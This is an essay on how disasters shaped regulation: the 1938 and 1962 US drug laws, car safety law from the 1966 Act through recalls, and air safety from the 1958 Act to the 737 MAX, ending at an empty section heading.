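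The dispute that had killed the 1936 bill was also moving toward a settlement before anyone died. In March 1937 the Senate passed a separate bill to strengthen the FTC, and that summer the chairman of the House commerce committee began adding special powers over food, drug and cosmetic advertising to it. The House approved the result in January 1938 by 107 votes to 10, and the Senate agreed in March. The supporters of FDA control over advertising had lost, but the two chambers no longer had their main reason to disagree.

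### What the deaths changed

The disaster's clearest effect was on the content of the law. None of the bills from 1933 to early 1937 would have made a company show that a drug was safe before selling it. They would have let the FDA seize Elixir Sulfanilamide because it was dangerous, without the argument about the word "elixir", but only once it was on the market. Cavers thought it "quite possible" that the disaster would have happened even if one of them had been law. The drafters wanted to improve an agency that caught offenders after the event. Cavers thought a full licensing system was politically impossible in 1933, and he doubted that the science was ready for one.

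Within weeks of the deaths, Copeland introduced a short bill that prohibited the sale of a new drug unless the secretary of agriculture had found it "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, which the House committee added to the main bill. Under the section that became law, a company had to submit its safety investigations, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. The secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or showed danger, if the manufacturing was unreliable, or if there was too little information to judge. This was a weak form of premarket approval, because the company could start selling if the secretary did nothing for 60 days, or up to 180 if he asked for more time. The section took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June 1938, while most of the Act took effect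 a year later.

*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) argues that the law changed the FDA from a policing agency into one that evaluates new drugs. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that legislators accepted animal testing in haste and that drug development has been stuck with it since, although animals predict human reactions poorly. This is a fair warning about rules made after a shock, but animal tests would have revealed this poison. Cavers's detailed summary of the section mentions reports of safety investigations without specifying animals, so later officials probably share responsibility for the reliance on animal testing.

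There is less evidence that the deaths changed the date of the Act. The FDA's history says that public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress", and Ballentine says that the incident hastened it. Both houses asked for an official report on the deaths. But Cavers writes that five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

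The deaths did not subdue the opposition either. In April 1938 the House committee reported a bill that included a clause the apple growers wanted, under which any one of more than 80 federal district courts could block a regulation for the whole country. Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than have the new one with that clause. The House passed the bill with the clause intact on 1 June, and negotiators from the two chambers softened the clause later that month. The new-drug section met less opposition. Cavers records no serious fight over it, and the Senate passed Copeland's separate version without debate.

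In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, the political scientists Carpenter and Sin (2007) use the 1938 Act to test what they call the tragedy narrative, in which public outcry over a dramatic event makes politicians regulate. This is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter continued the argument in *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the FDA that a former FDA employee reviewed for the magazine Asterisk.

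Carpenter mainly argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress drove the change by deciding how the public would understand the deaths. According to the review, FDA officials had for some time wanted the power to approve drugs. The deaths got limited news coverage at first because most victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Sympathy grew after the Department of Agriculture's report drew attention to a white girl. Gaw identifies her as six-year-old Joan Nidiffer, whose mother had sent Roosevelt a letter and a photograph. The report included both, and many newspapers used the photograph. The report also presented the deaths as avoidable and set out how the law should prevent a repetition.

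This account convincingly explains how the deaths became a law, but it doesn't show that the law would have come without them. From 1933 on, the FDA's officials had their exhibit, their allies in the women's organisations and a cooperative senator. They were skilled policy entrepreneurs, but they still needed the poisoning to get premarket review into a bill. They had not managed it in four years, and after the poisoning they did so within months.

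### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The second American case followed the same pattern, but the law that passed was less closely related to the harm. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on drug prices in 1959. The FDA helped to draft a reform bill, but by the summer of 1962 the bill was making little progress. Thalidomide had by then injured thousands of children in Europe, and its West German maker had withdrawn it the previous November, but eight months of foreign evidence had not been enough to get the bill moving.

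The United States had not approved the drug because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, thought the company's tests were inadequate and refused to let its application take effect. As a graduate student in Chicago in 1937, she had helped with the animal experiments that confirmed what was poisonous in Elixir Sulfanilamide. The 1938 section gave her the power to refuse the application, and Ballentine credits it with saving the country from a larger disaster.

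It gave much less protection to people who took the drug in trials. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that the company had distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA hardly supervised such trials, and doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Of these patients, 624 were reportedly pregnant, and ten women who took the American supplies early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. Seidman credits luck and unusual dedication with preventing greater harm.

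In July 1962 Kefauver's staff leaked Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post*, who published it under a headline calling her a "heroine". President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and in October Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Carpenter, in the Asterisk review, sees the leak as a deliberate attempt to influence the bill. The disaster that focused American attention had mostly happened outside the United States. Kefauver's staff knew the story before the public did and chose when to release it, which fits badly with Birkland's condition that policymakers and the public learn of an event at virtually the same time.

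The amendments required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. Thalidomide maimed children, but it was an effective sedative, so this requirement would not have stopped it. The requirement came from Kefauver's long argument that patients were paying too much for drugs of doubtful value. His proposals to weaken drug patents, which would have affected prices more directly, were left out of the law. Other parts of the law did address the thalidomide disaster. Companies now had to submit a testing plan to the FDA before trying a drug on people, and patients had to consent.

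The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year in wasted spending on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that slower innovation and lost information cost $300 million to $400 million a year, and that weaker competition, by raising prices, cost another $50 million. A campaign that began with complaints about high prices may therefore have raised them. Seidman warns that the calculation rests on a long chain of assumptions and that Peltzman's treatment of safety is highly speculative. The burden on companies certainly grew. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

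### More harm, slower law

The size of the harm from thalidomide did not determine how fast the law changed. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, developed the drug and sold it in West Germany from 1957, and the country had several thousand affected children, more than any other. Britain had several hundred survivors, but its legal response came before West Germany's.

| Country | Harm from thalidomide | First response | Proof of safety before sale became a legal requirement |
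| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About ten births from American supplies | Kefauver–Harris Amendments, October 1962 | 1938 |
| Britain | Several hundred surviving children | Voluntary expert committee, 1963 | Medicines Act 1968, with licensing from 1971 |
| West Germany | Several thousand births | Companies must submit test reports, 1964 | Medicines Act of 1976, in force from 1978 |

Three countries are too few to settle the question, and the comparison is biased because the amount of harm depended partly on the law each country already had. The United States suffered less harm because it already reviewed new drugs. This also let it respond quickly, since it had an agency with the necessary staff and only had to add to an existing statute. Britain and West Germany had no equivalent system. Whatever had made their governments reluctant to create one before 1961, such as trust in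 doctors and companies, probably slowed them down afterwards as well.

West Germany's parliament had passed the country's first general medicines law in May 1961, six months before Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. The law required companies to register medicines but not to prove that they were safe. Having just finished one law, legislators may have been slow to start another. By 1976 European Community directives also required members to authorise medicines before sale, so it is unclear how much of the final law thalidomide can explain.

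The British case is better evidence that the disaster mattered. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of an anti-inflammatory drug, reports that officials in the 1950s worried about the new National Health Service's spending on medicines but avoided cost controls that might have disturbed relations with a valuable export industry. Thalidomide turned their attention to safety. The government then created the Committee on Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" scheme through which doctors report suspected side effects. Companies agreed to follow the committee's advice although no law required it, and the arrangement was working about two years after thalidomide was withdrawn. The law came only in 1968, so counting only statutes would miss the faster part of the British response.

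The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that more harm brings faster law. The harm may still have had an effect within each country, and in Britain it probably had a large one.

### How much sooner did the 1938 Act come?

The speed-up for 1938 depends on whether one asks about the Act as a whole or about premarket review.

The lowest estimate of the speed-up for the Act as a whole is zero, which assumes that once Congress had settled the advertising dispute in March 1938, the House would have passed the bill that June even if nobody had died. If the House had instead let it lapse again, as it had in 1936, supporters would have had to start over in the new Congress of January 1939, without Copeland, who died four days after the House's final vote. The Act would then probably have passed between 1939 and 1941, making the speed-up one to three years. At the extreme, war would have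 delayed the bill until after 1945, making it seven years or more. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) is more doubtful than Cavers that a law was coming anyway, and holds that it might never have passed without public support. But the support it mentions includes the women's organisations, which were active long before the poisoning. If Cavers judged the politics correctly, zero to three years is a reasonable range.

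Without the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, premarket review would probably have come about three to 25 years later. The lower figure assumes that another untested medicine would soon have killed enough people to produce the same clause. That is quite plausible, since Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, warned in 1937 that manufacturers were bringing out new and relatively untried drugs almost daily. The upper figure assumes that no such disaster would have happened until thalidomide, which Americans could have bought in the absence of premarket review, and that a law would have followed by 1963. One reason to doubt the lowest figures is that Congress rarely revisited food and drug law. It had amended the 1906 Act only five times in 27 years, and never substantially. Legislators who had just passed a Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act without premarket review might well have thought drugs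 needed no further legislation.

### Harms that did less

When Campbell argued for a new law after the poisoning, he listed other drugs that had been killing people for years. Dinitrophenol, which people took to lose weight, had caused deaths and blindness and was still causing them. Cinchophen, a rheumatism treatment, had fatally damaged patients' livers. Radium preparations had poisoned others. These harms helped persuade the FDA that the 1906 Act was inadequate and gave it material for its exhibit, but they had not produced premarket review. They were spread over years, involved many sellers, and often affected people who were already ill. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had one cause, involved one manufacturer, and occurred within about two months of each other.

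Even a poisoning with one obvious cause may do little to bring about regulation where it is needed. *Diethylene glycol* lists deaths from the same solvent in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998. According to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*, more than 300 children, most of them under five, died in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia in 2022 after taking contaminated cough syrups, many of which came from India. A country that imports its medicines can't inspect the factories that make them, and the government that can inspect them isn't accountable to the parents of the children who were poisoned.

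Vioxx, a painkiller made by the American company Merck, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that the number of victims matters most. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The Asterisk review describes the FDA's failure to act quickly on the evidence as a major blow to its reputation. The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006.

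Congress nevertheless took three years to change the law, compared with eight months in 1937–38. Heart attacks are common, and no doctor could tell which patients would have had one anyway, so the harm was visible only in statistics. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 gave the agency power to order safety studies and label changes after a drug was on sale. It also renewed the fees that companies pay for drug reviews, which were about to expire and which both the FDA and the industry wanted to keep. Vioxx is probably why the bill included the safety powers, but the expiring fees better explain why it passed that month.

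## Why did US car safety law wait until 1966?

Congress tightened the drug law within eight months of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths in the autumn of 1937. That year, 37,819 Americans also died on the roads, but Congress did nothing about car design. It did not pass a comprehensive vehicle safety law until September 1966. The death counts below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

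| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1925 | 20,771 | 16.98 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 9.35 |
| 1955 | 36,688 | 6.06 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

More than 30,000 people died on US roads in every peacetime year from 1934. But annual deaths hardly changed between 1937 and 1961, while the distance Americans drove nearly tripled, so the death rate per mile fell by almost two-thirds. Anyone who looked at that rate could believe that the existing approach was working.

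### Blaming drivers

Road deaths had almost none of the features of a focusing event, since they happened every day and in every state. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* quotes President Truman's 1947 speech to a highway safety conference. If the previous year's deaths had all occurred at once in a single community, Truman said, "the whole world would have been profoundly shocked". He also called the falling death rate "a major victory in the campaign against carelessness".

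The usual explanation for crashes was carelessness. At the first of these conferences, in 1946, Truman complained that anyone in his home state of Missouri could buy a driving licence at the corner drug store for 25 cents. As a senator he had tried to pass federal licensing rules, but the bill failed in the House over the states' right to control their own roads. The conference produced a programme on accident records, traffic laws, teaching, policing, road design, licensing and publicity, but it did not ask manufacturers to change their cars.

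Because crashes were blamed on careless drivers, the deaths did not count as a failure of policy. On this view, no company or federal official had done anything wrong, and the remedy was to persuade people to drive better. The view also suited the car industry. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) reports that Ford advertised a package of safety features in 1956, the model did not sell, and manufacturers concluded that safety was bad for business. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, later wrote that car makers and insurers financed the main road safety groups because that was cheaper than building safer vehicles.

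The industry was largely right about what causes crashes. A federal survey in 2008 attributed about 95 per cent of them to driver error or road conditions and 2.4 per cent to vehicle failure. But the cause of a crash is often not the cause of the injury. A driver may hit a tree because he looked away, but be injured because the steering column crushes his chest. Nader and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, each published an article in April 1959 arguing that manufacturers already knew how to make cars that protected people in a crash. Government researchers also found that most accidents involved normally responsible drivers near the limits of their ability, which made it less plausible that better driving manners would solve the problem.

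### The hearings, the book and the detectives

The death rate began to rise after 1961. By 1965 annual deaths were 30 per cent higher than in 1961, and the growth in driving could no longer explain all of the increase. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had campaigned on road safety as governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety on 22 March 1965. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) counts 11 hearings and 46 witnesses over the following year. Nader advised Ribicoff's subcommittee without pay.

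Nader's book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, came out that November. Its best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, a sporty car made by General Motors (GM), which he said tended to lose grip at the rear and roll over. The book sold steadily but not spectacularly. On 2 March 1966 President Johnson sent Congress a road safety bill that would have allowed, but not required, the government to set vehicle standards.

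Meanwhile, GM had hired private detectives through a lawyer to look for something that would discredit Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives about why he was unmarried and whether he was anti-Semitic. On 11 February, the day after he testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee, two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a police lieutenant told them to leave. When the subcommittee's chief counsel, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed."

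GM admitted to a "routine investigation" on 9 March. On 22 March its president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing, though he said he had not known about the investigation and denied some of the allegations. The book became a bestseller. The Senate passed the safety bill in June by 76 votes to 0, the House approved the final version in August by 365 to 0, and Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September.

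### Harm or scandal?

Car safety was on the agenda before the scandal. A week before GM admitted anything, Ribicoff's hearings had been running for almost a year and the president's bill was already before Congress. A law giving the government some power over car design would probably have passed in 1966 or 1967 without the scandal. If "regulation" means a statute, the scandal therefore sped it up by a year or two at most, and possibly not at all.

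Congress made the bill stronger. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported in 1966 that the White House had asked for optional powers because it expected Congress to balk, but members of Congress complained that the bill was too weak. Ribicoff objected that no new features would be compulsory before the 1970 models. An online exhibit from the University of Delaware describes how the Senate committee then replaced the optional powers with a duty to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, despite the industry's opposition. Ribicoff would probably have found the bill too weak even without the scandal, but the scandal made it much harder to defend the manufacturers. The trade paper *Automotive News* called the law far stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. The final votes were unanimous, but they aren't evidence of the scandal's effect because the argument was over by then.

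The invasion of Nader's privacy, rather than any crash, changed minds in March 1966. The danger he was best known for describing was later put in doubt, when government tests in 1972 found that the Corvair was no more likely to roll over than comparable cars. The scandal was effective because it shifted blame from reckless drivers, who had been held responsible for decades, to a company that had hired detectives to silence a critic. This fits the result of the Cambridge Analytica experiment.

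Road deaths still mattered, because the figures had worsened over several years and the people who had spent those years working on the problem had a proposal ready. In 1964 Congress had told the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars, to set safety requirements for those cars. *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, a 1966 essay in Time, reported that the agency ordered 17 safety features after the manufacturers' association got the list softened. Congress told the new regulator to base its first rules on existing standards, which everyone took to mean this list.

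The politics had also changed. The Congress that passed the Act had created Medicare the year before. An identical scandal in 1956 would have come under a president who favoured voluntary campaigns and a Congress that left road safety to the states. Joan Claybrook, who worked on the 1966 bill as a congressional aide and later ran the regulator, described the earlier period as "decades of dithering over conferences and studies" in a 2006 statement, *As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain*.

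### From standards to recalls

The Act gave the regulator, called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970, two main powers. It could set standards that every new car had to meet and make manufacturers notify owners of defects. Manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks some of them afterwards, whereas the drug law introduced premarket approval.

Congress expected NHTSA to make cars safer mainly by setting standards. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst explain why, over its first fifty years, the agency turned from forcing new technology on manufacturers to recalling defective cars. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and judges wanted real-world evidence that the technology was practical. The agency usually had little, because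 its standards were meant to require technology that was not yet in wide use. It lost six of the ten cases it fought over its rules between 1968 and 1978.

The airbag shows how long this could take. Around 1970 the agency began work on a rule requiring passive restraints, which protect people in the car even if they do nothing. In 1972 a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule because its crash test was not "objective" enough. The ruling left in place a cheaper option that Ford had promoted, an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front fastened their seat belts.

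Drivers hated the interlock. Safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it or any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The Carter administration issued a new passive restraint rule in 1977. The Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981 before it took effect, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the cancellation was arbitrary.

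The next version of the rule, in 1984, would lapse if enough states made people wear seat belts, which gave manufacturers a reason to campaign for seat-belt laws. Too few states passed laws that met the conditions, so the rule stayed. In 1991 Congress required airbags specifically, in all new cars by the 1998 model year. When it did, manufacturers already planned to put them in 90 per cent of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year.

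Tens of thousands of people died on the roads each year between the 1972 ruling and the 1991 mandate, but their deaths did not speed up the rule. During most of the 1980s, NHTSA's leaders opposed new standards, and John Dingell, a congressman whose district included Ford's headquarters, blocked car safety bills in the House committee he chaired. According to an engineer at NHTSA, the agency's head kept sending back a proposal for child-seat hooks that cost a dollar per car, asking for one that cost 97 cents.

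Recalls faced far fewer obstacles. Courts accepted that a safety-related part was defective if it failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if the agency could not show why it failed or that anyone had been hurt. The 1974 law that banned the interlock also made manufacturers pay for repairs. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70, over 39 million in 1976–80, and nearly 100 million in 2014 and 2015 combined.

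A recall fits the public's idea of justice better than a standard does, because it deals with a fault that has already been discovered and there is a company to blame. But recalls can do little about most crashes, which are caused by drivers. Mashaw and Harfst found no solid evidence that the benefits of recalls match their cost, which they put at roughly $4 billion a year. They also cite one statistical study estimating that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10 per cent, so recalls may be more effective than Mashaw and Harfst suggest.

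Cary Coglianese, another law professor, disputes Mashaw and Harfst's history. He told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA kept issuing a substantial body of rules after its defeats in court and that recalls did not increase. By his own count, final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the following decade. Some decline was to be expected, because a new agency has to write its whole rulebook at the start. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting documents doesn't measure what the rules achieved. In 2002 NHTSA could link only ten of its 43 active standards for cars and light trucks to lives saved, and those with much effect all dated from 1974 or earlier.

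### What the 1966 Act achieved

The Levin Center repeats an estimate by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, that the legal changes saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. Assuming that Americans would have kept dying at the 1966 rate per mile for the next 48 years gives almost exactly that number. That is a poor guess at what would have happened without the Act, since the rate had already fallen by 60 per cent between 1937 and 1966.

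NHTSA's estimate is about a tenth as large. It calculated that safety technology in vehicles saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002, including 44,483 from improvements it classed as voluntary. It also estimated that without any of this technology, the death rate for people in cars and light trucks would have fallen from 4.61 per 100 million miles to 2.18, compared with the actual 2002 rate of 1.25.

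Even the smaller figure may overstate the law's effect. Manufacturers had introduced all 18 life-saving car technologies covered by the agency's standards before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. But some manufacturers probably installed them because they expected a rule. The early history of the government's purchasing list suggests this, since the industry adopted some of the listed features in cars for ordinary buyers.

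Seat belts accounted for about 60 per cent of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving between 1983 and 2002, largely because more people wore them after the states made it compulsory. Airbags accounted for less than 5 per cent. Changing drivers' behaviour did save many lives, but it took laws rather than slogans, and it worked only because the cars had belts.

### Pinto, Firestone and the ignition switch

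Later scandals involved product defects that had killed people, so they are a more direct test of whether visible harm changes the law.

| Outcome | Ford Pinto | Firestone tyres | GM ignition switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Magazine exposé in 1977, then trials | Recall and hearings in 2000 | Recall and hearings in 2014 |
| Bills proposed | A 1979 bill to punish managers who hid dangers | Several in autumn 2000 | Several from March 2014 |
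| Law enacted | No federal car safety law | TREAD Act, November 2000 | Parts of the FAST Act, December 2015 |
| Content | Rear-crash standard came before the exposé | Defect reporting and tyre rules | Higher fines, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Enforced and lasting? | Recall of 1.5 million cars in 1978 | Reporting lasted but did not catch the GM defect | Record fines in 2014–15, then very few |

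Ford began selling the Pinto in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* accused Ford of knowingly leaving the danger unfixed to save money. In February 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a badly burned boy. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Ford recalled the cars that June.

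The rule that would have prevented many of these fires was already in force when the exposé appeared. The agency had extended its fuel-tank standard to rear-end crashes starting with the 1977 models, which went on sale in the autumn of 1976, about a year earlier. The scandal therefore did not speed up the standard. It did affect the older cars, which the new standard did not cover, and how much manufacturers feared juries.

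The Firestone tyre failures are the best evidence that visible harm produces fast law. Firestone recalled millions of tyres in August 2000 after their treads came off at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked 271 American deaths to the tyres. Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act without opposition, and President Clinton signed it on 1 November, less than three months after the recall.

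The TREAD Act of 2000 made modest demands. It required NHTSA to update its standard for car tyres, which was more than thirty years old and so out of date that the agency had stopped enforcing it. The industry itself wanted a new one. The act also moved the tyre's identification number to the outside of the sidewall, so that owners could check whether a recall covered it. The one fairly new requirement was a system to warn drivers about under-inflated tyres, which NHTSA had been studying since the 1970s. The agency's first version of that rule was so weak that a federal court threw it out in 2003 at the request of consumer groups. Without the act, NHTSA might have taken many more years to issue even these small rules.

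The Act also required manufacturers to send the agency regular reports of deaths, injuries and complaints so that it could spot defects early. The agency still missed a faulty ignition switch in several GM models that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM employees had known of problems with the switch for about a decade when the company began its recall in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found NHTSA's data and analysis inadequate and made 17 recommendations.

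Congress responded in December 2015 as part of a large transport funding bill, the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act. The act raised the maximum fine from $35 million to $105 million, extended the period of free repairs from ten years to 15, and offered whistleblowers a share of the penalties. Exploding airbags made by the Japanese company Takata were also causing a scandal, so the law can't be attributed to the ignition switch alone. The funding bill determined when Congress acted, much as the expiring drug-review fees did after Vioxx.

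Enforcement changed sooner than the law did. NHTSA collected $126 million in penalties in 2014, more than in the previous 43 years combined, and imposed $470 million in 2015, still under the old limits. But *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, a blog post by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, reports that the agency's only fine in 2018 was $20,000, against a Ford dealer in Indiana that had sold recalled cars without repairing them. The post mentions that the earlier penalties may have frightened the industry into obeying the rules, but concludes that enforcement seems to depend more on which party is in power.

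## Why do air accidents lead to rules more reliably than other harms?

The airbag took about twenty years to go from a proposed rule to a legal requirement. Air safety regulation can move much faster. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off, because four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Although nobody died, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. It didn't need a new statute because it had held that power for decades.

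### From wreckage to rule

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and is independent of the FAA, which makes the rules. According to the NTSB's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, its job is to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, but only significant events on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. So officials don't have to judge a plane crash significant before the NTSB investigates it.

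Investigators recover the flight recorders, and the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union send specialists to help. Federal law keeps the Board's reports out of civil lawsuits, which gives companies less reason to hide what they know. The Board then publishes what it considers the probable cause and sends recommendations to whoever could act on them. The FAA explains on its database of this correspondence that recipients may decline a recommendation but must formally reply with reasons. The Board follows up until it can close the recommendation, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

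Most changes therefore don't need a policy window, because the investigation turns a crash into a defined problem, the recommendation is a ready proposal, and the FAA can adopt it without a vote in Congress. People who want an independent investigator for AI incidents usually have this arrangement in mind.

The system is good, but the FAA does not always act on the Board's recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis of recommendations since 2000, found that the Board had sent the FAA 1,396. The Board had closed nearly 25 per cent of them as "unacceptable action" or replaced them with a new recommendation after a later crash. The FAA's official acceptance rate in the second half of the 2000s was 82 per cent. That figure includes recommendations the agency had agreed to but not yet carried out. Of the 3,990 recommendations the Board had closed by then, 77 per cent led to action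 it found acceptable.

The FAA's acceptance rate was not unusually high. NHTSA, the car regulator, accepted 89 per cent of the Board's recommendations, even though its rules stalled for decades. The difference is that the FAA had received far more recommendations, 4,429 compared with NHTSA's 335, which was two-thirds of all those the Board had sent to agencies in the Department of Transportation. An acceptance rate also gives a trivial change to a manual the same weight as a new device in every cockpit, and some of the accepted changes would have happened anyway.

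Air travel also has features that favor regulation and that investigators could not reproduce in other industries. Pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and their union lobbies for safety rules. A single crash can kill many people at once. Airlines lose customers when people are afraid to fly, so they have more to gain from a rule that binds all their competitors than car makers in the 1950s thought they did.

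### The Grand Canyon and the 1958 Act

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on the two planes. According to CBS News, they were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots alone were responsible for avoiding other aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated accidents, concluded only that the pilots had not seen each other. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the collision "a major factor" in the 1958 creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called.

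But reform had begun before the collision. In 1953 a government report found that civil aviation policy was working well. By February 1956, four months before the collision, President Eisenhower was worried enough to appoint Edward Curtis to plan the country's aviation facilities. *Air Law*, a contemporary note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that in May 1957 Curtis recommended creating an independent aviation agency by 1959. That August Congress created a temporary board to modernise air traffic control.

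In April and May 1958, two collisions between military jets and airliners killed 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. *Air Law* holds that it took several disasters to make Congress act. The FAA's *A Historical Perspective* also credits the coming arrival of jet airliners, which would have made the old system harder to defend even without a crash.

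The Act dealt directly with what had gone wrong by giving one agency control of the airspace that civilian and military aircraft shared. It also moved safety rulemaking to that agency from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept accident investigation until the NTSB took it over in 1967.

The collisions brought the agency forward by only a few months if Congress would have kept to Curtis's timetable without them. But the armed forces had reason to resist a law that reduced their control of airspace, and a delay could easily have pushed the bill past the 1960 election. An estimate of between a few months and three years seems reasonable, and the 1958 collisions probably account for more of the speed-up than the Grand Canyon collision does.

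### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash, but it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault while Boeing worked on new software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft would crash over the fleet's lifetime. China grounded the MAX within a day of the second crash, and most other countries followed before the FAA did on 13 March. The power to act overnight is of limited use if the regulator trusts the manufacturer. Congressional investigators later blamed weak oversight and what Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft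 certification* describes as an overly cosy relationship between the FAA and Boeing.

The MAX grounding lasted twenty months. Congress included the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in a spending bill that President Trump signed two days before the plane returned to service in the United States in December 2020, according to The Air Current. The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of their own designs on its behalf. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* lists the main provisions: closer supervision of this delegation, an independent review of how Boeing used it, more money for FAA safety staff, protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement that manufacturers run formal systems for finding and managing hazards.

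The two accidents probably sped up regulation considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* points out that Congress had been encouraging the FAA to delegate more. Congress had passed a law encouraging this further 24 days before the Lion Air crash. Without the accidents, Congress probably would not have reversed direction within the next decade.

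But part of the law did not last. From 27 December 2022, one section barred the FAA from approving any new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots their warnings in one place and in order of urgency. No version of the 737 had one. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that few people expected the ban to affect the 737, because Boeing had two years to get its last two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, approved. But the FAA had become more careful since the crashes, so approval took longer, and Boeing was going to miss the deadline.

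AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Congress then exempted both models. In return, Congress required safety additions across the MAX fleet, including a third source of data on the wing's angle to the airflow and a way to silence persistent false alarms. Boeing reasonably argued that pilots who switch between versions of the same aircraft are safer with matching cockpits. But the exemption weakened the response to the confusing warnings that investigators had linked to both crashes. It came two years after the law, when the possible cancellation of aircraft was a more immediate concern than the accidents.

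### Advice that the FAA did not take

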